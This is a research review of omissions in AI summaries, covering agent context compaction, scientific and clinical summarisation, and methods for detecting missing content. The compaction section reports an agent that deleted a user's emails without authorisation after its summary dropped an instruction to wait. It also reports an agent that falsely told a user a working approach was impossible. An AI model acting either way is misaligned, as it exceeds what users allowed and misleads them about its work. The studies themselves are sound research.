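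Asking a model to be concise removes more than repetition. In *Beyond Truncation*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction "Be concise" shortened three small open models' answers to general questions by 36% to 50%. In a sample of the same models' ordinary answers, only 2% to 5% of sentences restated an earlier one, so there was little repetition to cut. Alyosify and colleagues conclude that the models wrote different, smaller answers.

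A user may expect a short answer to be the long one without its padding. Alyosify and colleagues propose testing whether any method that shortens text keeps more of the full answer than a plain cut-off at the same length. They tried 23 families of methods that require no extra training, including prompts for concision. None selected content better than the cut-off unless the researchers supplied information about what was worth keeping. The test counts any departure from the full answer as a loss, so it would penalize a short answer that made a different but equally good point.

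One of the methods ended an answer early if the model had written a set amount and was unsure of its next word. In an audit of 17 answers, the method cut eight short, seven of them mid-sentence. It removed 56 sentences that contained new content and none of the 12 that repeated something.

Even apparent repetition can be necessary. Alyosify and colleagues built a filter that hides a sentence only when a second model judges that the text already shown implies it. The results scored well on automatic measures, but when the researchers read 936 of the cuts, they judged that 59% had harmed the answer. In a list of names, for example, the filter hid "It is a unisex name" under one name because the same sentence had appeared under another. A filter like this could remove "take with food" from the second medicine on a list because it had already appeared under the first.

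Raising the original filter's confidence threshold did not help, because two identical sentences imply each other even when they describe different things. The researchers then let the filter compare text in a list item only with other text in the same item, and added several other restrictions. On new prompts, the harmful share fell to about 10%.

#### Older evidence from novels

Summaries of whole books require far more compression. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people to check AI summaries of recent novels they had already read for pleasure. The study covered 26 books and 130 summaries by five models. The average book had about 121,000 tokens and the average summary about 600, a compression ratio of roughly 200 to 1.

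The readers wrote free-form comments, and the researchers sorted the reported omissions into events, details, characters, relationships and themes. Depending on the model, readers complained about missing information in 52% to 85% of summaries. They reported missing events in 33% to 65% of summaries and missing significant details in 17% to 39%. For two of the models, they reported that a crucial character was missing from 23% of summaries.

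The position of content in the book mattered, as well as its type. Claude 3 Opus drew the fewest complaints about omissions, but readers said at least a fifth of its summaries gave too much weight to the ending. It processed long stretches of text at once, while three of the other models summarised short pieces and then merged the results.

These figures are probably too low, because Kim and colleagues did not ask the readers to list every gap. All five models are now long out of date, so the categories are more useful than the rates. The study also did not vary summary length, so it cannot show which omissions a longer summary would have avoided.

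### Losing the limits of a scientific finding

A summary can keep a finding and drop the words that limit it. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) looked for this omission in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarized 200 abstracts, half from general science journals and half from medical journals, and 100 full medical articles.

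They called a conclusion "generalised" if it had at least one of three features, and "restricted" otherwise:

- It makes a claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", without saying how many people or which ones.
- It describes a result in the present tense, as if it held beyond the people in the study.
- It recommends an action.

One of the medical abstracts concerned dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. Its 43-word conclusion included two weekly doses, a comparison with placebo, the 26-week duration, the other treatments the young patients were taking, and the finding that the drug had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's 18-word summary called dulaglutide an effective and safe option for improving blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes. It kept the condition and the benefit but left out the doses, the duration, the comparison and the negative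 result.

The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. Only 20 of the abstracts themselves contained one. The second column gives the results for a plain request, and the third for a prompt that also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
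| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | Not tested |

Llama 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek produced generalised conclusions 26 to 73 percentage points more often than the abstracts did, depending on the prompt. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many generalised conclusions, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Asking for accuracy made most models generalise more and roughly doubled the overall odds of a generalised conclusion. Setting the randomness of the output to its minimum lowered those odds by 76%.

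For the full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also examined summaries that experts had written for other physicians. These were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of containing a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high for an AI summary as for an expert's summary of the same article (odds ratio 4.85). A short summary can therefore keep the limits of a finding, at least when an expert writes it for other experts.

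The study counts some changes that many readers would not consider omissions. For example, it classes a conclusion as generalised if "was associated" becomes "is associated", a change that saves no space. The study also did not vary the length of the summaries. Compression may explain some of the lost qualifications, as the dulaglutide example suggests, but it cannot explain the change of tense.

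Two later papers suggest other possible causes. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that two leading models interpreted unquantified claims differently from scientists. It suggests that models may write broader conclusions because they read such claims more broadly than the authors intended. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) had one model judge the strength of each paper's main result from different parts of the paper. In some fields, the model judged the result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. An AI summary based on the abstract can therefore be overconfident even if it keeps every qualification in the abstract, because the authors had already left others out.

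### Which instructions compaction removes

When an agent's history is compacted, the summary that replaces it has to preserve the user's instructions as well as the facts. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. An AI model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, then judged whether an agent with only the summary would still know about each one.

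The summaries preserved 81% of the constraints, but the losses were uneven:

| Kind of constraint | Example | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Show a warning under a certain condition | 6.2% |
| Instruction on how to work | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Exclusion | Don't touch a certain file | 36.8% |

A second judge from another company put the overall loss at 24.5%, compared with the first judge's 19%. Both found that the summaries lost feature requirements least often, but they ranked the other two categories in opposite order. The evidence therefore suggests that summaries lose instructions about how to behave more often than instructions about what to build, but it doesn't show that they lose exclusions more often than other instructions about behaviour.

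Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. Salle and colleagues also ran agents on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild an existing program from scratch. The opening prompt contains three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Missing rules per summary ranged from 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

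#### Why exclusions are hard to recover

Salle and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agent can recover from its own work. If a summary omits a requested feature, the agent can reopen its files and find the code it has already written for that feature, but the files contain no record of an omitted restriction such as "don't touch the login page". Benchmark scores can therefore stay high after compaction even though the agent has lost the user's restrictions.

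This explains why losing an exclusion does more damage, but not why summaries lose exclusions more often. If anything, a summary with limited space should use it for what the agent can't look up. Salle and colleagues suggest that the model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and an agent can continue without knowing the restrictions. Repetition may also contribute. An agent that builds a feature writes code for it, tests it and reports on it, so the feature appears many times in the history, while an agent that obeys a prohibition usually has no reason to mention it again.

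Results in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fit the idea that repetition helps content survive. The paper's test suite, ConPact, inserts a standing instruction, such as a ban on deleting emails without confirmation, into a history of about 100,000 tokens and checks whether the instruction survives compaction. On average, the methods tested kept 17% of these instructions. Instructions were more likely to survive if they were repeated, marked as important, or placed near the end of the history.

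Wang and colleagues also tested 126 naturally occurring constraints from reports of software problems. No method kept more than 28.6% of them, far below the 81% that Salle and colleagues found. The two studies used different summarisers and counted different things. Wang and colleagues excluded the task itself, while feature requirements made up more than a third of Salle and colleagues' list. Both studies nevertheless found that summaries tend to lose instructions about how to work. In ConPact, summaries lost these more often than any other type, while preferences were among the best preserved.

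One of the ConPact experiments comes close to a length-budget test. Wang and colleagues varied the length of the history from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, while the summaries stayed about the same length, so the compression ratio rose roughly tenfold. In sessions where the agent used software tools, retention reached about 90% for the shortest histories and fell as the histories grew. At 100,000 tokens, the open model gpt-oss-120b kept at most 38%, no matter how strongly the user had worded the instruction.

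Lack of space may not be the main reason summaries drop the instruction. The inserted instruction came at the start of the history, so a longer history also moved it further from the request for a summary. When the researchers halved the history from 100,000 to 50,000 tokens, retention improved for instructions at the start and in the middle but not for those at the end. If space were the problem, retention should have improved at the end too.

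#### When the agent acts on the summary

An agent can break an instruction that its summary leaves out. Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails to delete from an inbox but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, a user message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

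The summaries kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the instruction (37%). Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13 but not to zero, so losing the instruction was not the only cause.

The evidence from real coding sessions is weaker. Among constraints that became relevant again, agents broke 7 of the 24 that the summary had lost (29%) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19%). This difference could be due to chance. Half of the lost constraints never became relevant again.

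Summaries can also lose the reasons behind a decision. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) studied one session in which a coding agent had found a way to do exactly what the user wanted. After its first compaction, the agent built a workaround instead and told the user that the original approach was impossible. When the researchers reran the session from that point without compaction, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. The agent had stated the decision only in its private reasoning, which the summarizing program did not receive, so choosing content better could not have preserved that statement. The agent's later messages and actions still contained clues to the decision.

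Wang and colleagues' remedy is to keep standing instructions in a list separate from the summary. A small model reads only the user's messages, copies any standing instructions into the list, and attaches it to each summary. This preserved more than 90% of the instructions. On a test with two possible answers, where guessing would give 50%, compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. A hospital could similarly attach the patient's full allergy list to every summary, so that the list isn't cut to make room for other content.

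### Which content is most at risk

The table lists the evidence on five types of content that readers might fear losing. None of the studies measured all five, and most did not vary summary length.

| Content | Evidence that summaries drop it early | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | Most models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested broadened scientific conclusions. Astrophysics summaries rarely covered limitations. | Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Astrophysicists also gave limitations a low rating (2.3 out of 5). |
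| Quantities | In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, statistical significance appeared mainly from 100 words up. The dulaglutide summary lost the doses and the duration. | The main outcome usually survived, though not necessarily with its figures. |
| Exceptions | The dulaglutide summary lost the one outcome that the drug did not change. | No study counted exceptions separately. |
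| Negative instructions | Salle and colleagues found that summaries lost 36.8% of exclusions. The inbox agent's summaries usually lost the ban on acting. | Most exclusions in real sessions survived. Summaries lost positive instructions on how to work about as often. |
| Rare events | Kim and colleagues found that summaries of novels often left out key events, though these were not necessarily rare. | Adverse effects kept a steady place in summaries of trial abstracts. |

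The evidence is most direct for the loss of quantities, because it comes from a test that varied length and compared the results with physicians' priorities. *SUMONE*'s poor results on questions about dates also support this. The loss of qualifications is well documented in older models, but brevity's role in it is unclear.

Negative instructions are clearly at risk in compaction. Woolford and Suzuki also cite an experiment in which prohibitions decayed faster than requirements. But instructions to an agent differ from facts in a document, and none of these studies tested whether a summary of a hospital record would drop "do not restart the anticoagulant" sooner than "restart the anticoagulant". The line in the earlier example, "Stop the anticoagulant until 14 March", combines a restriction with a date, so it falls into two of the at-risk categories.

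The finding on adverse effects is only partly reassuring. Few abstracts mentioned adverse effects, but when one did, its authors had already judged them important enough to include in a text of about 290 words, and the summariser only had to keep them. A single episode of bleeding in a long hospital record may take up one line among thousands, and no author has yet picked it out as important. Expert reviews of clinical summaries test that situation more directly.

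## Tests of the methods that detect omissions

To catch a missing line about bleeding before a doctor relies on the summary, a hospital needs a way to detect omissions. Existing methods differ mainly in whether they rely on a person, an AI model, or doctors' past summaries to judge which information is important.

### Older scores that favour longer summaries

Before AI models could check individual claims, researchers usually scored a summary by its similarity to a reference summary written by a person. The ROUGE family of scores counts shared words and phrases, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings. These scores don't identify missing facts. Most of them also depend on length, as *Length Does Matter* (Guo and Vosoughi, 2023) showed for 14 scores on news articles, how-to guides and Reddit posts.

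Most scores rose with the length of the summary, even among articles and references of similar length. Longer summaries might have been better, so Guo and Vosoughi shuffled the summaries and scored each one against the reference for a different article. On news, moving a summary up by ten percentiles in length raised the simplest ROUGE score by 0.72 points out of 100. With shuffled summaries, the score still rose by 0.46, even though the extra words were about a different story. BERTScore rose by 0.27 with matched summaries and fell by 0.42 with shuffled ones.

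Guo and Vosoughi's remedy estimates the score a summary would have earned at the reference's length, then removes part of the difference between the actual score and that estimate. Removing a quarter of the difference brought the scores' rankings of summarisers closer to people's ratings of coherence. This is weak evidence about coverage, and Guo and Vosoughi note that readers in law and medicine may accept a longer summary if it is more complete.

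Scores such as ROUGE and BERTScore may reveal nothing about what the strongest models omit. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) found no correlation between either score and the number of facts missing from GPT-4's medical notes.

### Claim recall and the choice of weights

Claim recall measures missing content directly. A person writes a reference summary, software splits it into claims, and a model checks whether the AI's summary contains each one. Developers can also use the result as a training reward, as in the clinical-notes experiment.

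Suppose the reference for a hospital stay has ten claims. Summary A covers nine of them and misses the instruction to stop an anticoagulant, so its plain recall is 0.90. If that instruction has a weight of 5 and every other claim a weight of 1, the weights add up to 14 and the summary earns 9, so its recall is 9/14, or 0.64. Summary B includes the instruction but misses two minor claims:

| | Plain recall | Instruction has weight 2 | Instruction has weight 5 |
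|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A, without the instruction | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Summary B, without two minor claims | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

A is better if the instruction counts for less than two minor claims, and B is better if it counts for more. A hospital that requires a recall of 0.80 would accept A at a weight of 2 but reject it at a weight of 5. The result therefore depends on the choice of weights, which cannot be determined from the summaries alone.

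Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, have an AI judge set the weights. The judge rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question, and again for how central it is to the topic. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and add them, with a multiplier for each. Weighted recall is then

$$\text{Recall}_w = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{covered}} w_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}$$

where *w*<sub>i</sub> is the weight of fact *i*. A fact with both ratings at 5 counts four times as much as one with both at 2, and twice as much as one with both at 3. If the judge gives the anticoagulant instruction top marks and the other nine claims 2s, summary A scores 0.69. If it gives the others 3s, summary A scores 0.82. A one-point change in how the judge rates the minor claims would therefore reverse the hospital's decision.

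Jafari and colleagues tested six models on general questions and biographies instead of summaries, and took the reference facts from Wikipedia and other web sources. The models covered highly important facts better than the full set of relevant facts. Making more claims did not always improve recall much. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for every reference fact and had a plain recall of 44%, while GPT-4o mini made 5.2 and had a plain recall of 43%. The retrieved evidence supported 29% of Gemini's claims and 39% of GPT-4o mini's.

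Lin and colleagues point out that human references are of limited practical use because they are the documents the hospital wanted the AI to write. Developers can use them to test a summariser in advance, but a doctor reading a new patient's summary will not have one. Recall against a reference also does not penalise a summary for leaving out a fact that the reference omits too.

### Checking coverage against the source

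Without a reference, a detector can compare the summary with the source. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, tried three ways of doing this for answers that draw on several texts. They used collections of texts that contradict one another, together with answers that reflected only some of the texts, so they knew roughly what each answer had left out. They also checked 50 results by hand for each method:

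| Method | How it looks for missing facts | Results with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Splits the texts and the answer into claims, then has a model judge whether one claim implies another | 48% |
| Question answering | Writes questions about the texts, answers them from each text and from the response, and compares the answers | 66% |
| Direct request | Gives a model all the material and asks it to list the covered and missing facts | 88% |

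Entailment takes the most work of the methods. With 20 claims in the answer and 50 in the sources, the model has to make 4,450 comparisons. It receives each pair of claims without the surrounding text, which probably explains many of its errors.

The direct request did surprisingly well, but its accuracy varied more between models than that of question answering. In long texts it sometimes failed to recognise the same fact in different words. Question answering also broke the texts into more facts, which lowered its recall scores. When Dejl and colleagues applied both methods to answers by the open model gpt-oss-120b, average recall was 0.71 by question answering and 0.83 by direct request. Recall figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same method.

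All three methods filter out facts that a model classifies as irrelevant to the user's question, then weight the remaining facts equally. They would give the anticoagulant instruction the same weight as any other relevant fact.

### Weighting a fact by its effect on the diagnosis

MED-OMIT takes its weights from what a doctor might do with the information. Schumacher and colleagues designed it for the part of a medical note that covers the patient's complaint, history, medicines and allergies, which doctors use to work out possible diagnoses. GPT-4 carries out each step:

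1. It reads the conversation between doctor and patient and lists up to ten possible diagnoses.
2. It extracts the facts from the conversation and identifies those that the note omits. A fact counts as omitted even if the note drops only one detail, such as the word "severe" from "severe pain".
3. It grades each fact as critical, important or other, which sets a penalty of 1, 0.5 or 0.1 for omitting it.
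4. It groups the facts that support or count against a diagnosis for the same underlying reason. A fact in a group of *n* has an alternative penalty of 1/*n*.

Each omitted fact is scored by the highest penalty it receives, and the note's score is the sum of these penalties. Grouping raises the penalty for omitting a fact that is the only sign of a less likely diagnosis. Pain and swelling at the same joint both suggest inflammation, so each has a grouping penalty of 0.5, because a doctor who reads about one could still suspect inflammation. If a meal of iceberg lettuce is the only sign of a Listeria infection, omitting the meal has a penalty of 1, even though the infection is unlikely.

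One of the paper's patients is a 49-year-old woman with fatigue and dizziness. GPT-4's note left out her low haemoglobin (penalty 1), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5) and three facts with a penalty of 0.1 each: a trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers and the absence of breathlessness. The penalties add up to 1.8. A plain count would give five omissions, three of them details that few doctors would want in the note, though Schumacher and colleagues point out that the trip could be critical if the doctor suspected Lyme disease.

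To validate MED-OMIT, Schumacher and colleagues had three doctors judge 330 facts from 60 conversations. The doctors recorded whether the note included each fact, how many diagnoses the fact supported or counted against, and how much omitting it would affect the diagnosis. Schumacher and colleagues report broad agreement between the doctors and MED-OMIT. The notes written by GPT-4 also scored best, but this is weaker evidence for the method because GPT-4 also did the scoring.

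Diagnosis is only one use of a summary. Knowing that a patient takes an anticoagulant may help explain a bleed, but the instruction on when to restart it doesn't affect the diagnosis and could easily fall in the lowest grade. If that instruction had a weight of 0.1 and the other nine claims 0.5 each, summary A, which omits it, would have a recall of 0.98, compared with 0.64 under the earlier weights. A hospital would therefore need different weights for a summary that guides treatment.

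### An AI judge with two thresholds

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built a detector that flags sentences in the source for a clinician to review. It also limits, on average, how many omissions go unflagged. GPT-5-mini rates every source sentence five times for importance and five times for coverage, on three-point scales worth 1, 0.5 and 0. CARE averages the ratings and flags a sentence if

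$$\text{importance} \ge \tau \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - \text{coverage} \ge \gamma$$

Suppose the anticoagulant line gets three ratings of "essential" and two of "relevant," so its importance is 0.8. It also gets four ratings of "fully covered" and one of "partly covered," so its coverage is 0.9. On summaries of hospital stays, CARE set τ at 0.30 and γ at 0.05, so it would flag the line. With γ that low, a sentence that passes the importance threshold goes unflagged only if all five ratings are "fully covered."

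#### How CARE sets the thresholds

CARE needs a set of calibration documents in which the omissions are known. For most of the experiments, a larger model, GPT-5, labelled the omissions. It used a human-written summary as a guide to what was important, then checked what the AI's summary had covered. The loss for each document is the share of its omissions that CARE fails to flag, or zero if the document has no omissions.

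The researchers divided each threshold's range into steps of 0.05, which gives 441 pairs of thresholds. CARE tests the pairs in a fixed order, starting with those that flag the most sentences, and checks whether the calibration documents rule out an average loss above 15%. It stops at the first pair that fails and, from those that passed, uses the one that flags the fewest sentences. The fixed order matters because searching all 441 pairs for the best result could pick one that passed by luck.

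CARE guarantees, with at least 95% confidence, that the average loss on new documents of the same kind is at most 15%. It needs at least 19 calibration documents, because even a perfect result on *n* documents gives a p-value of 0.85<sup>n</sup>, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 19. The importance and coverage thresholds also have to be set together. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated the importance threshold alone and then added a coverage threshold, the average loss rose to between 19% and 50%.

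#### Omission rates in five datasets

The table lists the datasets in order of compression ratio. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the summaries.

| Source of the summaries | Sentences per source | Compression ratio | Omission rate | Source sentences flagged | Documents with an unflagged omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 8 | 1.6 | 9.3% | 26% | 3% |
| Consultations | 52 | 1.8 | 11.4% | 29% | 12% |
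| Hospital stays | 115 | 6.7 | 48.6% | 62% | 63% |
| Discharge records from one institution | 359 | 10.0 | 61.0% | 66% | 94% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 12.9 | 43.5% | 72% | 56% |

Bedi and colleagues describe the omission rate as "per sentence", but their counts suggest that the denominator is the number of important sentences. In 16 of the hospital-stay documents, GPT-5 labelled 574 of the 1,808 sentences as important and 279 of those as omitted. The omissions are 48.6% of the important sentences, which matches the table, and 15.4% of all sentences. In smaller samples from the radiology and consultation data, omissions are 8.5% and 14.8% of important sentences, close to the table's figures, and about 3% of all sentences in both cases. The 61% omission rate for discharge summaries is therefore probably a share of the sentences that GPT-5 considered important rather than of the whole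 record.

Omission rates are much higher in the three datasets with high compression, as theory predicts. But the datasets also differ in other ways. A radiology report is short and formulaic, while a discharge record combines about 25 notes from one admission. About a fifth of the discharge record's sentences repeat earlier ones, so one missing fact can count as several omissions. The human-written summaries that define importance also served different purposes. The articles have the highest compression but not the highest omission rate. To isolate the effect of compression, researchers would have to summarise the same documents at several lengths and apply the same standard of importance to each.

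#### What the guarantee leaves open

CARE met its target on all five datasets, with average losses between 2% and 10%, but for the long documents it had to flag 62% to 72% of the source. A clinician who reviewed all those sentences would save little time compared with reading the whole record. Most of the long documents still had at least one unflagged omission, because the guarantee applies to the average share of omissions, not to every omission in every document. The loss also doesn't depend on severity, so an unflagged allergy counts no more than an unflagged detail of the patient's diet. Bedi and colleagues say that CARE could weight omissions by severity, but that their datasets have no weights that clinicians have validated.

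The guarantee also depends on whose labels define an omission. Two clinicians labelled 15 of the consultations. CARE's average loss was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, above the 15% target. The sample is small, and the clinicians disagreed more about omissions in consultations than in hospital stays. A hospital could calibrate CARE directly on its own clinicians' labels, but it would still have to choose which labels to use when the clinicians disagree.

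#### The clinician study

Three clinicians each reviewed 25 AI summaries. They had CARE's flags for 37 of the 75 reviews and worked without them for the other 38. In each review, they highlighted important content that was missing and then edited the summary. The percentages in the table are shares of the omissions that GPT-5 had labelled.

| Measure | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted or CARE flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
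| Omissions that the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions that CARE flagged | None shown | 56.7% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The paper's main result is the rise in assisted coverage from 50.4% to 79.0%. This measure counts every omission that CARE flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag. Coverage from the clinicians' own highlighting rose by about ten points, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). They highlighted only about half of the sentences that CARE had flagged, perhaps with good reason, since fewer than one flag in five matched an omission in GPT-5's labels. The clinicians' own highlights matched one slightly less often.

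There is also no evidence that the flags improved the finished summaries. When GPT-5 checked 70 of the edited versions, the omission rate had fallen by about 12 points whether or not the clinician had seen flags. The study therefore shows that CARE presented reviewers with more missing content in the same time. It had only three readers, all co-authors, so it can't show how other doctors would respond. The flags also came from an earlier version of the system.

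### Salience learned from past summaries

Rating the importance of every sentence is expensive, and it accounted for most of CARE's cost of about $0.87 per document on the discharge records. OmitEHR, the detector that Lin and colleagues built, also assesses salience and coverage separately, but it learns salience from what doctors included in the past.

OmitEHR's training data came from 5,000 hospital admissions at one academic medical centre, with 2.9 million sentences of notes. GPT-5-mini labelled each sentence by whether the doctor's own account of that hospital stay reflected it, and just over a third were reflected. A smaller model then learned to predict these labels from each sentence's wording, its position and the rest of the record. For a new patient, OmitEHR ranks the sentences by predicted salience. An AI judge checks whether the new summary covers each of the top 100, and OmitEHR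 flags those that are missing.

Screening a summary this way takes under 20 seconds and costs between $0.03 and $0.13. The AI judge checks at most 100 sentences, however long the record, but it also reads the notes they come from, so its cost varies with the length of those notes. OmitEHR can't flag a fact that appears only in sentences ranked below the top 100. On 750 held-out admissions, the top 100 included only 52% of the sentences labelled salient, though some of the rest may repeat facts already in the top 100.

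#### How well it matches clinicians

Two clinicians also graded 300 of the sentences. They agreed with each other at a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.65, and GPT-5-mini agreed with them at 0.45 and 0.41. The training labels therefore only roughly match the clinicians' judgement.

Lin and colleagues compared the learned model with an AI judge that rates importance from a prompt. They used AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Against GPT-5-mini's labels on the held-out admissions, the learned model scored 0.83 and the AI judge 0.81. Against the clinicians' labels on the 300 sentences, the learned model scored 0.82 and the AI judge 0.86, a difference that could be due to chance. The learned model's lead on GPT-5-mini's labels may therefore come partly from training on the same kind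 of label.

The blinded review of 250 flagged sentences, mentioned earlier, is better evidence, because clinicians judged the sentences themselves. These were OmitEHR's ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries. For the same summaries, the clinicians also reviewed the top ten from a pipeline that used GPT-5-mini to judge salience:

| Confirmed omissions per summary | OmitEHR | AI-judge pipeline |
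|---|---|---|
| At least one clinician agreed | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Both clinicians agreed | 2.8 | 0.7 |

Both clinicians agreed that at least one of OmitEHR's candidates was an omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. For the AI-judge pipeline, they agreed on at least one in 12 summaries. OmitEHR's advantage came from the lower-ranked candidates. Among the top candidates, the clinicians confirmed 48% of OmitEHR's and 52% of the pipeline's.

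These figures measure precision, the share of flagged sentences that were real omissions. They do not measure how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because the clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission and search for gaps. The researchers also did not include sentences they knew to be harmless, so the clinicians' own false-alarm rate is unknown. Each flagged sentence came with a short AI-written explanation of its context, which may have made some seem more important.

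#### Inherited gaps

A model that learns from past summaries also learns what those summaries leave out. If doctors at the hospital rarely mention when to restart an anticoagulant, sentences about this will be labeled not salient in the training data. OmitEHR will then rank such sentences low for the next patient, so it would miss the same omission that the doctors made.

Some of the gaps in the doctors' summaries may have been harmless in their original setting. The account of the hospital stay is only one section of a discharge summary, so a doctor may leave out a dose because another section lists the medicines. OmitEHR would learn to ignore the dose, even when the reader has only that account. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors' summaries may not capture everything important. A hospital could look for gaps that OmitEHR learned from the summaries by having clinicians review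 some low-ranked sentences as well as the flagged ones.

### Changing one fact in the source

Karkehabadi and colleagues test coverage without asking a model whether a fact is present. Their method, COVERAGE-TRACE, changes one fact in the source, leaves the summary as it is, and measures how much less probable the summary becomes. If *X* is the source, *X*′ is the altered source and the summary *S* has *T* tokens, the measure is

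$$\Delta = \frac{1}{T}\Big[\log p(S\mid X) - \log p(S\mid X')\Big]$$

where *p* is the probability that a language model gives to the exact words of the summary. Suppose the altered source says "until 14 April" instead of "until 14 March". A summary that includes "14 March" now contradicts its source, so its probability should fall and Δ should be large. A summary that omits the date should be almost unaffected, so a small Δ suggests an omission.

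Suppose the change cuts the probability of the word "March" from 0.90 to 0.05 and affects nothing else. Its logarithm falls by 2.9, which gives a Δ of 0.10 in a 30-token summary and 0.01 in a 300-token one. The same fact produces a weaker signal in a longer summary, so a cut-off that works for short summaries could lead to false reports of omissions in long ones.

The researchers built 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one with a chosen fact and one without it, and scored them with four open models. Averaging over up to three altered versions of the source gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, and using one gave between 0.71 and 0.78. The best method that read only the text reached 0.64. The signal depended on changing the chosen fact. AUROC fell to about 0.54 with alterations from other pairs and to about 0.50 when the researchers deleted an unrelated passage. Deleting the chosen fact worked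 about as well as replacing it.

But much of the signal comes from wording rather than meaning. A summary often borrows words from its source, so rewording the source can make the summary less probable even if the facts stay the same. Karkehabadi and colleagues measured this effect by paraphrasing the chosen fact, then subtracted it from the score. On the 76 pairs with a usable paraphrase, the adjusted score had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.62, compared with 0.71 to 0.78 for the unadjusted score when it also used one alteration. In one pair, just replacing "simple" with "straightforward" reversed the order of the two summaries.

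An automated check found construction faults in 12 of the 80 pairs, but removing those pairs barely changed the results. With one of the models and a single alteration, the method worked best for quantities (AUROC 0.89) and less well for qualifications (0.77) and the reasons behind decisions (0.72), though no group had more than 24 pairs. Even with quantities and dates, the method could miss a loss of detail. When a summary replaced "two years" with "several years", the method failed to identify it as the one with the omission under any of the alterations.

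## Clinical evidence: expert review and hospital use

Clinicians who compare AI summaries with patients' records often find that the summaries omit relevant information. Reported omission rates range from about 3% to 47%, largely because researchers count omissions differently.

### Why omission rates range from 3% to 47%

The lowest rate comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), which counts errors by the sentence. It found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47% across 450 clinical notes, according to Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*.

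*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest omission rate, measured as the share of summaries with at least one omission. GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 each summarised the emergency doctor's notes from 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department that ended in discharge. Two trainee emergency doctors then compared every summary with the note. Of GPT-4's summaries, 47% left out at least one relevant fact, 42% contained hallucinations, and 10% contained statements that contradicted the note.

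The reviewers' comments describe 64 omissions in those 47 summaries. The notes averaged about 800 words, or perhaps 40 sentences. If ten of those sentences mattered to the next doctor, and each omission corresponds to one sentence, the same 64 omissions produce very different rates:

| What the rate is a share of | Calculation | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences in the notes | 64 of 4,000 | 1.6% |
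| Important sentences | 64 of 1,000 | 6.4% |
| Summaries | 47 of 100 | 47% |

On these assumptions, the emergency summaries had fewer omissions per sentence than the notes, which had a rate of 3.45%. The 1.6% estimate is probably too low, because a few omissions covered several sentences (one summary left out all the X-ray and scan results). Still, most of the gap between 3% and 47% could come from the choice of denominator.

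The amount of source material also matters. Williams and colleagues gave the model a single note, while a hospital stay can produce dozens. In CARE's tests, omission rates were far higher for discharge records, which combine many notes, than for radiology findings.

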